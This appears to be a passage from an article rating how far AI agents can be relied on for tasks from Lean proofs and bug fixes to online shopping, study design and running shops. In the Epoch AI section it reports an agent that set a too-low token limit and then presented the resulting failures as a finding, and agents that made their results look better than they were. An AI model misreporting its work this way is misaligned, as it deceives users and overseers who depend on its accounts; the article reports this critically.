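| Proving a theorem stated in Lean | Very high for proofs that the checker accepts | Accepted proofs often turn out to prove the wrong statement |
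| Fixing a bug in a well-tested repository | High | Maintainers still reject half of the newest agents' passing fixes |
| Ordering goods on a live website | Fairly high, and rising | Agents that succeed on copied sites often fail on the real ones |
| Designing a graphic or planning a study | Uneven | An agent meets an employer's standard on most such tasks without specific practice |
| Inventing a training method | Low | An agent matches a human invention it has never seen and reports its results accurately |
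| Running a shop for a year | Lowest | Agents run many real shops and do as well as similar shops run by people |

An agent may never find a proof of a given theorem, but its failed attempts do no harm because the proof checker Lean rejects them. The remaining risk is that the theorem's formal statement doesn't match what mathematicians meant, which a person still has to check.

**Bug fixes.** Agents have practised fixing bugs more than almost anything else, and they can run the tests before submitting a fix. The rating isn't higher because maintainers rejected many of the test-passing fixes from an earlier generation of agents.

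**Online orders.** An order record is easy to check, agents can practice on copied websites, and the customer can usually cancel. But live sites change, and some owners don't want agents on them. Kourabi and Patel note that Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's agent. Making an agent better at shopping wouldn't remove that block.

**Graphics and study plans.** *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded agents on regular work at Epoch AI by the standards for employees. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and their output on every task would have needed revision. Agents did better at clearly defined work such as data analysis than at work requiring judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after seeing many examples of the house style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer,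 then presented the failures as a finding about the models. But Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Parts of this work will probably keep moving up the ranking one at a time.

Experiments on training methods are expensive and their results are noisy. The agents in Epoch AI's test also made their results look better than they were, so a user would have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit. This rating could change quickly, since AI companies have the computing power to give agents practice at this work and a strong reason to do so.

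Agents can write a good business plan for a shop and may handle many of the daily tasks well. But the most important decisions come up rarely, take months to show results and are hard to undo. One profitable year in one shop wouldn't show that agents can run shops reliably, since it could be luck. Testing that would require a large number of shops and a count of how often a person had to step in.
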